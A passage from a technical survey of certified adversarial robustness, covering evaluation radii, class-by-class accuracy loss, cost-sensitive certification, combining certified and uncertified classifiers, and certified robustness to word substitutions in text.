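Nurlanov and colleagues' version caps every radius, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. On CIFAR-10, a constant classifier averages 10 per cent of the maximum radius, while the Fast-IBP network with 75 per cent clean accuracy averages only 9 per cent. Their combined score, the square root of the product of clean accuracy and average radius, ranks the two sensibly, giving the network 26 and the constant classifier 10.

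Sun and colleagues recommend fixing a radius first, then reporting the best certified accuracy that any noise level achieves at that radius, as work on deterministic certificates already does. If the number of noisy copies may vary, they suggest publishing the whole distribution of vote shares. One classifier is then clearly better than another only if, for every share from one half to one, more images reach that share with it than with the other.

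### Choosing a radius

The threat should set the evaluation radius. If an attacker can change each stored colour value by at most 2 levels, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 covers the attack, and training for 8/255 would give up clean accuracy to protect against changes the attacker can't make. If the attacker can change values by up to 8 levels, a certificate at 2/255 rules out only some of the attacks. Many threats, such as a sticker on a road sign, don't fit a norm ball, so no choice of radius guarantees robustness against them.

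The distance between classes limits the radius at which a classifier can be robust on every image. Yang and colleagues found two MNIST images with different labels only 0.737 apart, the closest such pair in their search, so no classifier can be robust on both at a radius above about 0.37. Gowal and colleagues still certified 85 per cent of test images at 0.4, because few images with different labels are that close. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding limit is 27/255, well above the radii in use.

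The clean accuracy an application needs limits the training radius. If clean accuracy must be at least 75 per cent, the small AOL network in the table can be trained with a radius of 1/4 but not 1, which lowers its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 47.9 to 33.0 per cent. It makes sense to look for a better network before accepting that loss, since LipNeXt has 85.0 per cent clean accuracy and 43.3 per cent certified accuracy at 108/255.

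When two networks both meet the minimum, the expected share of attacks can decide between them. If a share q of inputs comes from an attacker limited to the evaluation radius, and the attacker picks those inputs at random, then

guaranteed accuracy = (1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · certified accuracy

At a radius of 108/255, AOL Large has higher guaranteed accuracy than LipNeXt only if attacks make up more than about 70 per cent of inputs. This threshold treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, AOL Large becomes the better choice once attacks exceed about 19 per cent of inputs. An attacker who can choose which inputs to alter will pick those that are correctly classified but not certified, which lowers the threshold from about 70 to 36 per cent if all mistakes are equally harmful.

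## Which classes and groups lose the most accuracy

In published class-by-class results, certified networks lose accuracy more heavily in particular classes than averages show. Most published scores for these networks are averages, which don't show how the loss is distributed. A ten-class network that loses 10 points of accuracy in every class has the same average loss as one that loses 100 points in a single class and none in the others.

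### Certified classifiers

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* reports smoothed classifiers' accuracy on their worst and best CIFAR-10 classes. The first row below is for a standard network without noise, and the other rows are for networks trained on noisy images. The averages come from similar networks by Cohen and colleagues. All figures are clean accuracies.

| Noise σ | Worst class | Average | Best class |
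|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | – | 96 |
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 83 | 93.4 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 77 | 89.2 |
| 0.5 | 42.4 | 66 | 81.9 |
| 1.0 | 20.8 | 47 | 72.8 |

From the first row to the last, accuracy falls by 57 points on the worst class and 23 points on the best. Cats have the lowest accuracy at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1, while cars have the highest at σ = 0.12 and ships at σ = 1.

Networks also certify few images of cats. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023), Xin, Chen and colleagues trained a network with noise of σ = 0.5 and certified 22.3 per cent of cat images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For birds and deer together, the figure was 29.3 per cent. A comparable network by Sun and colleagues certified 45.7 per cent of all images at the same radius and noise level.

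For networks trained with IBP and for 1-Lipschitz networks, papers usually report only averages. The closest evidence on deterministic certificates comes from *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018), which used COAP, Wong and Kolter's convex-relaxation method. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the network certified 64.4 per cent of trucks but only 42.8 per cent of dogs. On MNIST at 0.2, it certified 96.3 per cent of zeros and 77.7 per cent of eights, although its overall clean accuracy was 96.6 per cent.

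### Adversarially trained networks

The most detailed figures on accuracy loss by class are for adversarial training, which does not certify robustness. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one trained adversarially with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Class | Standard, clean | Adversarial, clean | Clean accuracy lost | Adversarial, under attack |
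|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 23.5 | 17.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 16.9 | 33.6 |
| Bird | 93.6 | 76.7 | 16.9 | 31.6 |
| Deer | 93.9 | 79.2 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Plane | 96.0 | 88.3 | 7.7 | 55.1 |
| Frog | 94.9 | 87.4 | 7.5 | 48.5 |
| Truck | 95.7 | 90.5 | 5.2 | 57.7 |
| Horse | 94.8 | 90.2 | 4.6 | 53.0 |
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 4.3 | 65.7 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 2.9 | 59.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the average loss is 10.4 points, but cats lose eight times as much as ships. Cats, dogs, birds and deer account for 69 per cent of the total loss. The dataset has the same number of images in each class, so rarity can't explain the differences. The order isn't completely fixed, since dogs lost more than cats in a larger network (17.2 points compared with 14.6). On SVHN, the digit 8 lost almost 14 points and the digit 1 only 3.5.

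### Why similar classes lose first

The classes that standard networks classify least accurately tend to lose the most accuracy. Xu and colleagues proved that this can happen even when average accuracy hardly changes. In their model, two classes follow normal distributions, and one is more spread out than the other.

Suppose the compact class is centred at −3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class at 3 with a standard deviation of 2. The single boundary with the fewest errors is at −0.78. It mislabels 1.3 per cent of the compact class and 3.0 per cent of the spread-out class. If an attacker can move every input by up to 1 towards the other class, the most robust boundary is at −0.34, which would be the best boundary if the centres were at −2 and 2. On unaltered inputs, this boundary mislabels only 0.4 per cent of the compact class but 4.7 per cent of the spread-out class.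 The average error rises only from 2.1 to 2.6 per cent.

The theorem describes the most robust linear classifier, regardless of training method, so it also applies to certified linear classifiers. It doesn't exactly match real networks, because every class in the table above loses accuracy.

Results for pairs of classes show the role of similarity more directly. In Zhang and Evans's MNIST network, about 10 per cent of nines were not certified against perturbations that would make the network classify them as fours. For ones classified as nines, the share was 0.26 per cent.

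Xu and colleagues found that smoothing and adversarial training both do badly on cats and dogs and well on cars and ships. Neither method uses bounds on neurons, so this pattern is evidence against loose bounds as the reason some classes lose so much more accuracy than others. Loose bounds could still reduce accuracy in every class.

How cats and dogs are "similar" is less clear. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images and found no cat and dog close enough for the balls around them to overlap at a radius of 8/255. The standard network also labels 88.7 per cent of cats correctly, so the images contain enough information to recognize most of them. Cats and dogs probably differ mainly in details that small perturbations can change, or in robust features that take many examples to learn. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by testing whether extra training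 images raise accuracy on cats more than on ships.

### How noise erases a narrow class

Smoothing has a further effect that depends on the shape of a class's decision region, the set of inputs to which the network gives that label. Suppose a base classifier on a line assigns one class to everything between −1 and 1 and another class to everything else. At zero, the narrow class's share of the vote is

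Φ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ)

The share is highest at zero, so once the share there falls below one half, at σ = 1.48, the smoothed classifier never predicts the narrow class. In the table, the narrow class's inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Noise σ | Vote share at zero (%) | Certified radius at zero | Narrow class labelled correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.4 | 0.85 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 68.3 | 0.48 | 93 |
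| 1.4 | 52.5 | 0.09 | 48 |
| 1.5 | 49.5 | none | 0 |

The base classifier and the smoothed classifier at σ = 0.5 are both perfectly accurate. Somewhere between σ = 1 and σ = 1.5, the smoothed classifier stops predicting the narrow class. If that class makes up a tenth of the inputs, overall accuracy is still 90 per cent.

In higher dimensions, less noise is enough to make a small decision region vanish. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, so it moves most noisy copies of an input out of a ball of radius 1 once σ exceeds about 1/√d. A region of that shape and size vanishes at σ = 0.65 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in 50.

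All possible images with d colour values fit in a ball of radius √d/2. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* concludes that if all the inputs a network assigns to a class lie inside this ball, no image can be certified as that class at σ = 0.71 or above. But Cohen and colleagues certified many CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1, so their network must also assign inputs far outside the range of real pixel values to those classes. The theorem explains how a class can lose all its certificates, but it can't be used to predict which photographs a trained network will mislabel.

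Training on noise extends the regions. Without it, smoothing a standard CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5 left more than three quarters of the classes with zero accuracy, while one class reached 98 per cent. Training on noise can also overcorrect, because it enlarges the regions of compact classes most and may expand them into neighbouring regions. Using 10 noisy copies of each training image instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy from 55 to 68 per cent at σ = 0.25, but only from 22 to 28 per cent at σ = 1. With 50 copies, the worst class's accuracy fell to zero at σ = 0.5.

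### Rare classes and demographic groups

Training usually minimizes the average loss, so classes with fewer images have less influence. When robustness is hard to achieve, a network can lower its worst-case loss by misclassifying a rare class as a common one, since a classifier that always predicts the common class is perfectly robust.

Xin and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers on HAM10k, a set of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. Their figures imply that about 17 per cent of the test images were malignant, so a classifier that calls every lesion benign would be right 83 per cent of the time. Plain noise training at σ = 0.5 reached 82.9 per cent accuracy but recognized only 15 per cent of malignant lesions, and it certified 11.8 per cent of them at a radius of 0.5. Training with SmoothMix reached 83.1 per cent accuracy but recognized fewer than 1 per cent of malignant lesions.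 It is unclear how much of this failure comes from smoothing, because the results for a standard classifier appear to contain an error. Xin and colleagues report that it recognized 39.3 per cent of malignant lesions with a precision of 3.4 per cent, which is impossibly low if 17 per cent of the images are malignant.

There is much less evidence on demographic groups. Xu and colleagues warn that a robust face-recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less well than others, but they did not test one. They do not report accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity, and neither do Xin and colleagues, Zhang and Evans or *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*. A group with few training images could lose accuracy in the same way as malignant lesions, but nobody can infer the size of that loss from results for classes such as cats and ships.

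### Class weights and class-specific radii

Xu and colleagues tried to make performance more even across classes in adversarial training. Their method repeatedly measures performance on held-out images from each class and gives more weight to the clean errors of any class that performs well below average. For boundary errors, it can raise the class's weight, enlarge its training radius to at most 16/255, or both. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255.

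| Treatment of boundary errors | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Under attack, average | Under attack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.5 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 17.3 |
| Class weights | 84.0 | 77.5 | 42.4 | 26.7 |
| Class radii | 83.1 | 75.1 | 48.1 | 24.5 |
| Both | 83.0 | 73.2 | 47.3 | 30.5 |

The worst class gains 7 to 11 points of clean accuracy, while average clean accuracy falls by at most 1.5 points and rises on SVHN. Part of the gap between classes therefore comes from the choice of training loss. Enlarging the radius for weak classes is the opposite of ACERT's approach, which shrinks it for hard images.

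### Certifying only the costly mistakes

Some mistakes, such as labelling a malignant lesion benign, matter more than others. Cost-sensitive certification assigns a cost to each pair of true and predicted classes, and a certificate has to rule out only the changes in prediction with a cost above zero. Zhang and Evans added a penalty for these changes to the ordinary training loss. Their COAP baseline, which tries to prevent every change, had 68.2 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

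| Changes to prevent | Clean | Certified, baseline | Certified, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to any class | 69.3 | 42.8 | 71.1 |
| Truck to any class | 68.5 | 64.4 | 84.6 |
| Any class to deer | 73.3 | 83.0 | 96.2 |
| Any class to ship | 75.2 | 90.6 | 96.9 |

Clean accuracy rose in every row because the networks no longer had to protect against all other changes, but their protection against those changes became weaker. The last row also shows that at least 7 points of the baseline's average accuracy loss came from requiring protection against every mistake at once.

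Xin and colleagues brought the idea to randomized smoothing. If p is the winning class's vote share and q is the largest share among the classes that would be costly mistakes, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Suppose σ is 0.5 and an image gets 60 per cent of its votes for "cat", 30 per cent for "dog" and 1 per cent for "truck". The certified radius is 0.19 if "dog" counts as a serious mistake, but 0.64 if only "truck" does. Within the larger radius, an attacker may still change the prediction from "cat" to "dog".

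They also trained networks to enlarge these radii. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, their method certified that 93.5 per cent of cat images couldn't be misclassified as dogs, and its overall clean accuracy was 80.9 per cent. Zhang and Evans's method certified 92.4 per cent, but its clean accuracy was 61.2 per cent.

For skin lesions, the share of malignant lesions recognized rose from 15 to 41.3 per cent when missing one was penalized ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Overall accuracy stayed at 83 per cent.

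The accuracy loss grows with the weight on the protected class. The next table shows the results as Xin and colleagues raised the weight of the robustness terms on CIFAR-10, with cats as the protected class and a radius of 0.5.

| Weight | Clean, all classes | Certified, cats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 22 |
| 2 | 68 | 45 |
| 3 | 67 | 51 |
| 4 | 63 | 73 |
| 5 | 60 | 76 |
| 6 | 58 | 81 |

The first 29 points of certified accuracy for cats cost 2 points of overall clean accuracy, and the next 30 points cost 9.

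Reducing the error on one class can increase it on another, even when the average barely changes. Compared with MACER, a smoothing method that treats all classes alike, cost-sensitive training cut the clean error on cats from 40.1 to 11.1 per cent. But the share of dogs labelled as cats rose from 13.6 to 44.3 per cent, and the total error on dogs rose from 31.0 to 53.5 per cent. The average error for the two classes fell only from 35.6 to 32.3 per cent. The training mostly moved the boundary between cats and dogs instead of making them easier to tell apart, so reweighting alone is unlikely to recover much of the average accuracy loss.

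On ImageNet, training to protect the single class "street sign" raised its certified accuracy to 84 per cent, compared with 58 per cent under plain noise training. SmoothAdv, which treats all classes alike, as plain noise training does, reached 70 per cent. Overall clean accuracy fell from 58.4 to 53.4 per cent. Street signs are only one of 1,000 classes, so almost all of that loss came from the other classes.

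## Combining an accurate model with a certified one

Another approach limits the guarantee to certain inputs, rather than to certain mistakes as cost-sensitive certification does. A router sends each input either to a certified network or to an accurate network without certificates, called the core network. The aim is to keep most of the core network's clean accuracy and most of the certified network's certificates.

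### When the certificate holds

The certified network's proof doesn't guarantee that the combined system is robust, because a perturbation may change which network the router selects. Suppose the certified network provably labels every input within ε of an image "cat". If a perturbation within ε makes the router switch to the core network, and the core network labels the input "dog", the system's prediction has changed even though the proof is correct.

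A certificate for the whole system is valid at radius ε if one of these conditions holds:

- The router provably makes the same choice everywhere in the ball, and the chosen network is certified at that radius.
- Every network that the router could choose within the ball is certified for the same label.

The second condition rarely helps, since core networks are usually too large to certify and haven't had certified training. The instructions for eth-sri's *ACE*, the code for an early system of this kind, recommend against trying to certify the core network.

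Suppose the router provably sends 40 per cent of inputs to a certified network that has 85 per cent clean and 70 per cent certified accuracy on them. The rest go to a core network with 95 per cent clean accuracy. Then

clean accuracy = 0.4 · 85 + 0.6 · 95 = 91 per cent

certified accuracy = 0.4 · 70 + 0.6 · 0 = 28 per cent

If these accuracies stayed the same whichever inputs the router picked, sending another 10 per cent of inputs to the certified network would lower clean accuracy by 1 point and raise certified accuracy by 7 points. Picking those inputs at random could achieve the same result. A perturbation can't influence a random choice, so the certificates would still hold for inputs sent to the certified network.

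A useful router must beat random routing by finding inputs on which the certified network loses little accuracy. Suppose the certified network has 94 per cent clean and 90 per cent certified accuracy on the easiest 40 per cent of inputs, and the core network is right on 93 per cent of the others. Sending only the easy inputs to the certified network gives 93.4 per cent clean and 36 per cent certified accuracy overall, both higher than if the same share of inputs were chosen at random.

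### Certified routers

*Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) introduced ACE, which uses deterministic certificates for both the router and the certified network. The router is either a separate selection network or a threshold on the certified network's entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. Low entropy means a confident prediction, so inputs with entropy below the threshold go to the certified network.

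On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, ACE reached 90.1 per cent clean and 27.5 per cent certified accuracy. No single certified network in the ℓ∞ table above has more than 82 per cent clean accuracy at that radius. But choosing at random between two stronger networks would now do better than ACE. Using the retuned SABR network 53 per cent of the time, and otherwise the standard model from *VanillaBench* with 99.44 per cent clean accuracy, gives the same clean accuracy as ACE and about 34 per cent certified accuracy on average. A combined system's high score can therefore come from its component networks rather than its router, though ACE's router may still have been useful with the networks of 2021.

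Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, built a version for randomized smoothing, called ACES. It handles an input as follows:

1. Run the certified network on many noisy copies. Each copy gives one vote for a class and one vote on the routing, depending on whether its entropy is below the threshold.
2. Compute a lower bound on the winning share of each vote. Each bound may fail with a probability of at most 0.05 per cent, so the total error rate stays at the usual 0.1 per cent.
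3. If the routing vote clearly favours the certified network, return its class. The certified radius is the smaller of the radii from the two votes.
4. If the routing vote clearly favours the core network, return the core network's class with no certificate.
5. If the routing vote is too close, return a class only if both networks agree on it, again with no certificate. Otherwise abstain.

With σ = 0.5, a class share of 0.99 certifies a radius of 1.16. If only 90 per cent of the noisy copies vote for the certified network, the routing, and therefore the prediction, is certified only up to a radius of 0.64. The adaptive-noise classifier of Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) follows the same rule when it certifies its choice of noise level.

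Horváth and colleagues combined a smoothed ResNet-50 with EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate standard network. The table gives their ImageNet results at σ = 0.5 and an ℓ2 radius of 1. The last column gives the certified accuracy of choosing randomly between the two networks at the same clean accuracy.

| Entropy threshold | Clean | Provably sent to the certified network | Certified | Certified, coin toss |
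|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (core network only) | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 31.8 | 28.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 75.4 | 47.8 | 35.8 | 12.9 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 62.8 | 39.2 | 23.5 |
| 1 (smoothed network only) | 57.2 | 100.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 |

The router does far better than random routing. At a threshold of 0.1, the system keeps two thirds of the smoothed network's certified accuracy and loses only 3.4 percentage points of the core network's clean accuracy. The router sends the easy inputs first. Of the 31.8 per cent of inputs provably routed at this threshold, the smoothed network correctly labels and certifies almost nine in ten. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 1 routes another 37 per cent of inputs but adds only 3 percentage points of certified accuracy.

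The trade-off is also favourable at a smaller radius. With σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, a network trained on noisy images had 68.8 per cent clean accuracy and 49.0 per cent certified accuracy. Adding the core network at a threshold of 0.3 raised clean accuracy by 9.8 points, to 78.6 per cent, and lowered certified accuracy by 3.4 points, to 45.6 per cent. Horváth and colleagues tested 500 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, but the gain in clean accuracy is clearly too large to be noise.

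Part of the gain comes from EfficientNet-B7 being a better classifier than ResNet-50. But when the core network was also a ResNet-50, the combination still had a larger average certified radius than single smoothed networks, especially at high clean accuracy. Average certified radius can be misleading, but the combination also did better at fixed radii. A combined system had 66.8 per cent clean accuracy and certified 22.6 per cent at a radius of 2, while the most accurate single network trained by the same method had 63.6 per cent clean accuracy and no certificates at that radius.

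A designer can also change the threshold without retraining either network, whereas a single certified network usually needs new training for each balance between clean and certified accuracy.

### Cascades and false certificates

A cascade uses certification to decide which network's label to return. It tries several certified networks in a fixed order and returns the label and certificate of the first that can certify the input. If none can, it returns the last network's label without a certificate.

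*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that such a cascade can issue false certificates even when every network's own certificates are correct. A version of the argument uses two networks that classify points on a line, with a radius of 1. Network A labels inputs above −0.5 "dog" and the rest "cat". Network B labels inputs below 1.5 "cat" and the rest "dog". Each network certifies inputs that are more than 1 away from its own boundary.

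| Input | Network A | Network B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dog, not certified | cat, certified | cat, certified |
| 0.6 | dog, certified | cat, not certified | dog, certified |

The two inputs are 0.6 apart, so the cascade's certificates contradict each other. Each network's own certificate is correct, since A predicts "dog" everywhere within 1 of the second input and B predicts "cat" everywhere within 1 of the first. The cascade fails because the perturbation changes which network's prediction it uses.

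To measure how often this happens in practice, Mangal and colleagues attacked the cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues published in 2018. The attack searches for a nearby input that one network certifies with a different label and no earlier network certifies. It also searches for nearby inputs on which the cascade falls back to the last network's uncertified answer. In the table, "false certificates" means the share of images with a correct label and a claimed certificate for which the attack found an adversarial example.

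| Data and radius | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed certified | False certificates | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 95.55 | 96.27 | 86.37 | 13.27 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56.21 | 65.41 | 88.87 | 7.67 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 52.65 | 64.87 | 10.47 | 58.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 16.04 | 20.83 | 17.67 | 17.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 51.65 | 58.65 | 3.41 | 56.68 |

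Every cascade that Mangal and colleagues tested issued false certificates, so none of the claimed certified accuracies is valid. On MNIST under the ℓ∞ norm, cascading also made the classifiers much less robust. Accuracy under attack was below the best single network's certified accuracy for only 7 of the 15 cascades, although Mangal and colleagues say this was almost always the case. All 7 CIFAR-10 cascades stayed above that certified accuracy, but a stronger attack might find more adversarial examples, so this doesn't prove that cascading helped on CIFAR-10.

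The proposed repair is a weighted vote. Each network votes for its label, and the label with the most votes wins. The system issues a certificate only if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one other label

Only the uncertified networks can change their labels within the ball, and in the worst case they all switch to the runner-up. The certificate is sound if the winner still leads in that case. In the two-network example with equal weights, B's certified vote for "cat" only ties with A's uncertified vote for "dog" at the first input, so the system doesn't certify that input.

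Voting helps only if the networks certify different sets of images that overlap enough. In a thought experiment by Mangal and colleagues, three networks each certify 50 of 100 images, and 75 of the images have certificates from exactly two networks, so the vote certifies those 75. If the networks instead each certified a separate set of 33 images, the vote would certify none, because a single certified vote can't outweigh two uncertified ones. Mangal and colleagues found it difficult to improve certified accuracy this way on realistic data.

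Requiring a larger radius can also make a cascade sound. If a network is robust within 2ε of an input, it is robust within ε of every point an attacker can reach. As long as its certifier can prove this at each such point, the system won't pass the input to a later network. With a 1-Lipschitz network the proof always succeeds, because the certified radius shrinks by no more than the input moves. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) uses the same larger region in its analysis of cascades whose members may abstain.

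An earlier network could still certify a perturbed input and determine the cascade's output, so all earlier networks must predict the same label at the original input, whether or not they certify it. A certificate at the perturbed input also covers the original input, so the network that issues it predicts the same label at both. This repair keeps the cascade's simple structure, but certified accuracy at ε then depends on the networks' certified accuracy at 2ε, which can be much lower.

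### Blending the outputs

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, avoid routing altogether. They run both networks on every input and average their class probabilities:

blend = (1 − α) · core network + α · robust network

An extended version of this work, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, sets out when the blend has a certificate. In the worst case, the core network gives a wrong class a probability of 1 and the right class 0. This shifts the blend towards the wrong class by 1 − α. The robust network outweighs it if its lead over every other class, throughout the ball, is at least

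(1 − α) / α

At α = 0.8 the required lead is 0.25, and at α = 0.6 it is 0.67. When α is below one half, no lead is large enough. The condition applies to any core network, so the core network needs no certificate.

The blend can raise clean accuracy because robust networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had an average lead of 0.85 on unaltered images that it labelled correctly and 0.43 on those it mislabelled. On images that it still labelled correctly under AutoAttack, the average lead was 0.77. If the robust network gives an unaltered image of a cat 50 per cent "dog" and 30 per cent "cat", and the core network gives it 100 per cent "cat", the blend at α = 0.6 gives 58 per cent "cat" and 30 per cent "dog", which is the correct label.

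A blended certificate can be expensive, though. If the robust network is a smoothed classifier with average probabilities h₁ for the top class and h₂ for the runner-up, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(α·h₁) − Φ⁻¹(α·h₂ + 1 − α))

With σ = 0.5, h₁ = 0.99 and h₂ = 0.01, the radius falls from 1.16 without blending to 0.41 at α = 0.8. Even if the smoothed classifier gave h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, the radius at α = 0.8 could not exceed 0.84σ.

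Bai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a core network of 98.5 per cent clean accuracy. They compared each blend with a single smoothed classifier that used less noise and had the same clean accuracy. When they computed both certificates from a general Lipschitz bound, the blend certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. With the tighter bound designed for smoothing, the single classifier certified more images. The blend's advantage therefore came from using the looser bound. They suggest that blending suits other Lipschitz networks better, because smoothed classifiers often make correct predictions with little confidence, but they didn't test such networks in this experiment.

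The best-known results for blending have no certificates. In adaptive smoothing, an additional network chooses α for each input. On CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, one such system reached 85.21 per cent clean accuracy and 38.72 per cent under AutoAttack. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) dropped the additional network and instead transformed the robust network's scores with a three-parameter function that widens the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence predictions. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than the best single robust model's, and its accuracy under attack was 0.87 points lower.

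Attacks on adaptive smoothing show why an uncertified choice of α is risky. Bai and colleagues trained one version of the choosing network only against a PGD attack without access to its gradients. On CIFAR-100, the system kept 40.0 per cent accuracy under that attack but only 23.5 per cent under AutoAttack with full access. The robust network alone kept 37.0 per cent. Training against stronger attacks raised the system's accuracy to 32.9 per cent, but that accuracy is not certified. A fixed lower limit on α would restore the certificate, since the condition on the lead would then hold for every value the network could choose.

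Bai and colleagues also proved that a perfect choice of α exists if the balls around differently labelled images don't overlap. With that choice, the blend would match the core network's clean accuracy and the robust network's accuracy under attack. But their construction sets α to zero exactly where the core network is right, so the network that chooses α would have to identify the correct label for every perturbed image. Finding a function that does this could be as hard as training an accurate robust classifier.

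### Whether the cost falls

In ACE, ACES and certified blends, every certificate depends on one from the robust network. Combining the robust network with an uncertified core network therefore can't raise certified accuracy above that of the robust network alone. The combination can only recover clean accuracy, and ACES recovers a good deal of it for a small loss of certificates. For a user who cares about average clean and certified accuracy, this improves on using either network alone.

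Combining the models reduces robustness on the inputs without a guarantee. At a threshold of 0.1 on ImageNet, the combined system labels 80.0 per cent of images correctly but certifies only 28.2 per cent at a radius of 1. Most of the others depend on a standard network, which has almost no resistance to attack. A single certified network often resists attacks even on images it can't certify. Routing loses much of this extra robustness, and certified accuracy doesn't measure the loss.

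With an entropy threshold, the unprotected images are the ones that are hard for the certified network to classify. Smoothed classifiers certify few images of cats, so a combined system would probably leave cats unprotected more often than cars or ships.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. If the attacker picks images at random, the combined system at a threshold of 0.1 has higher guaranteed accuracy than the smoothed network alone as long as attacks make up less than about 62 per cent of inputs. If the attacker can choose which images to alter, the limit falls to about 38 per cent, because the combined system classifies many more images correctly without certifying them.

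Better single classifiers have since outperformed ACES, and the gain is larger than the one from routing. The diffusion-denoised classifier of Carlini and colleagues has 77.1 per cent clean accuracy on ImageNet and 54.3 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 1, while ACES certifies at most 35.8 per cent at a similar clean accuracy. The comparison is uneven because the newer classifier used extra training data. A router could still be added to it, but its standard version is only 11.5 points more accurate on unaltered images, so routing could recover less accuracy.

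Routing could help more at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, where AD-CERT's clean accuracy is almost 38 points below a standard network's. A perfect router could recover all of that loss and keep AD-CERT's 35.84 per cent certified accuracy. But the router would also have to be a certified classifier at 8/255, so the loose bounds and limited training methods that reduce AD-CERT's accuracy would reduce the router's too.

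## Text, audio, tabular data and graphs

Almost all the evidence so far comes from images, where an attacker can change every number in the input slightly. In text and graphs, the attacker either replaces a word or link or leaves it alone, so a certificate has to cover a set of separate changes instead of a norm ball. If the causes of the accuracy loss on images are general, the loss should appear in these other kinds of data too.

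### Replacing words with synonyms

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), an attacker can replace any or all of the words in a text, each with one of up to eight neighbours in a space of word vectors that keeps antonyms apart. Even with one alternative per word, a 200-word review has 2^200 versions, too many to check one by one.

Jia and colleagues put the smallest box around the vectors of a word and its replacements, then pass the boxes through the network with IBP. Suppose "good" has the vector (1.0, 0.2), "great" (1.2, 0.1) and "fine" (0.7, 0.4). The box runs from 0.7 to 1.2 in the first dimension and from 0.1 to 0.4 in the second, so it also contains (1.2, 0.4), which is not the vector of any of the three words. To make the boxes fit better, they trained an extra layer that rearranges the word vectors first. Without this layer,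 they certified no more than 52.2 per cent of their development examples with any convolutional network.

On IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, certified training lowered a convolutional network's clean accuracy from 89 to 81 per cent. After this training, the network's certified accuracy was 74.2 per cent and its accuracy under attack was 75.0 per cent. On SNLI, where a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, certified training lowered a simpler network's clean accuracy from 83 to 79 per cent, and its certified accuracy was 72.7 per cent.

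On IMDB, the certified network classified only 86 per cent of its training reviews correctly, a smaller share than the ordinary network got right on new reviews, so a shortage of training reviews doesn't explain its lower accuracy well. Making the certified network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimization or tighter bounds might.

Synonyms also form chains, so small changes can connect texts with opposite meanings. If a network had to treat all neighbouring words alike, 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would merge into one group containing "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". This doesn't prove that accuracy must fall, because a classifier only has to be stable around real reviews.

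### When the exact robust accuracy is known

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, limited the attacker to a small number of changes per text, δ. A box around each word would allow all the words to change at once, so they used a tighter shape. They took the vector of each sentence with one change, moved it δ times as far from the original sentence's vector, and formed the smallest convex shape around these points and the original. This shape contains the vectors of all sentences with up to δ changes.

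The changes are so few that a computer can also try every combination and find the exact robust accuracy. The table gives results for SST (sentences from film reviews) and AG News (news articles in four classes). The attacker could make three changes on SST and two on AG News. Typos replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard.

| Data and changes | Training | Clean | Under attack | Exact robust accuracy |
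|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typos | Standard | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| SST, typos | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| SST, typos | Certified | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| SST, synonyms | Standard | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| SST, synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
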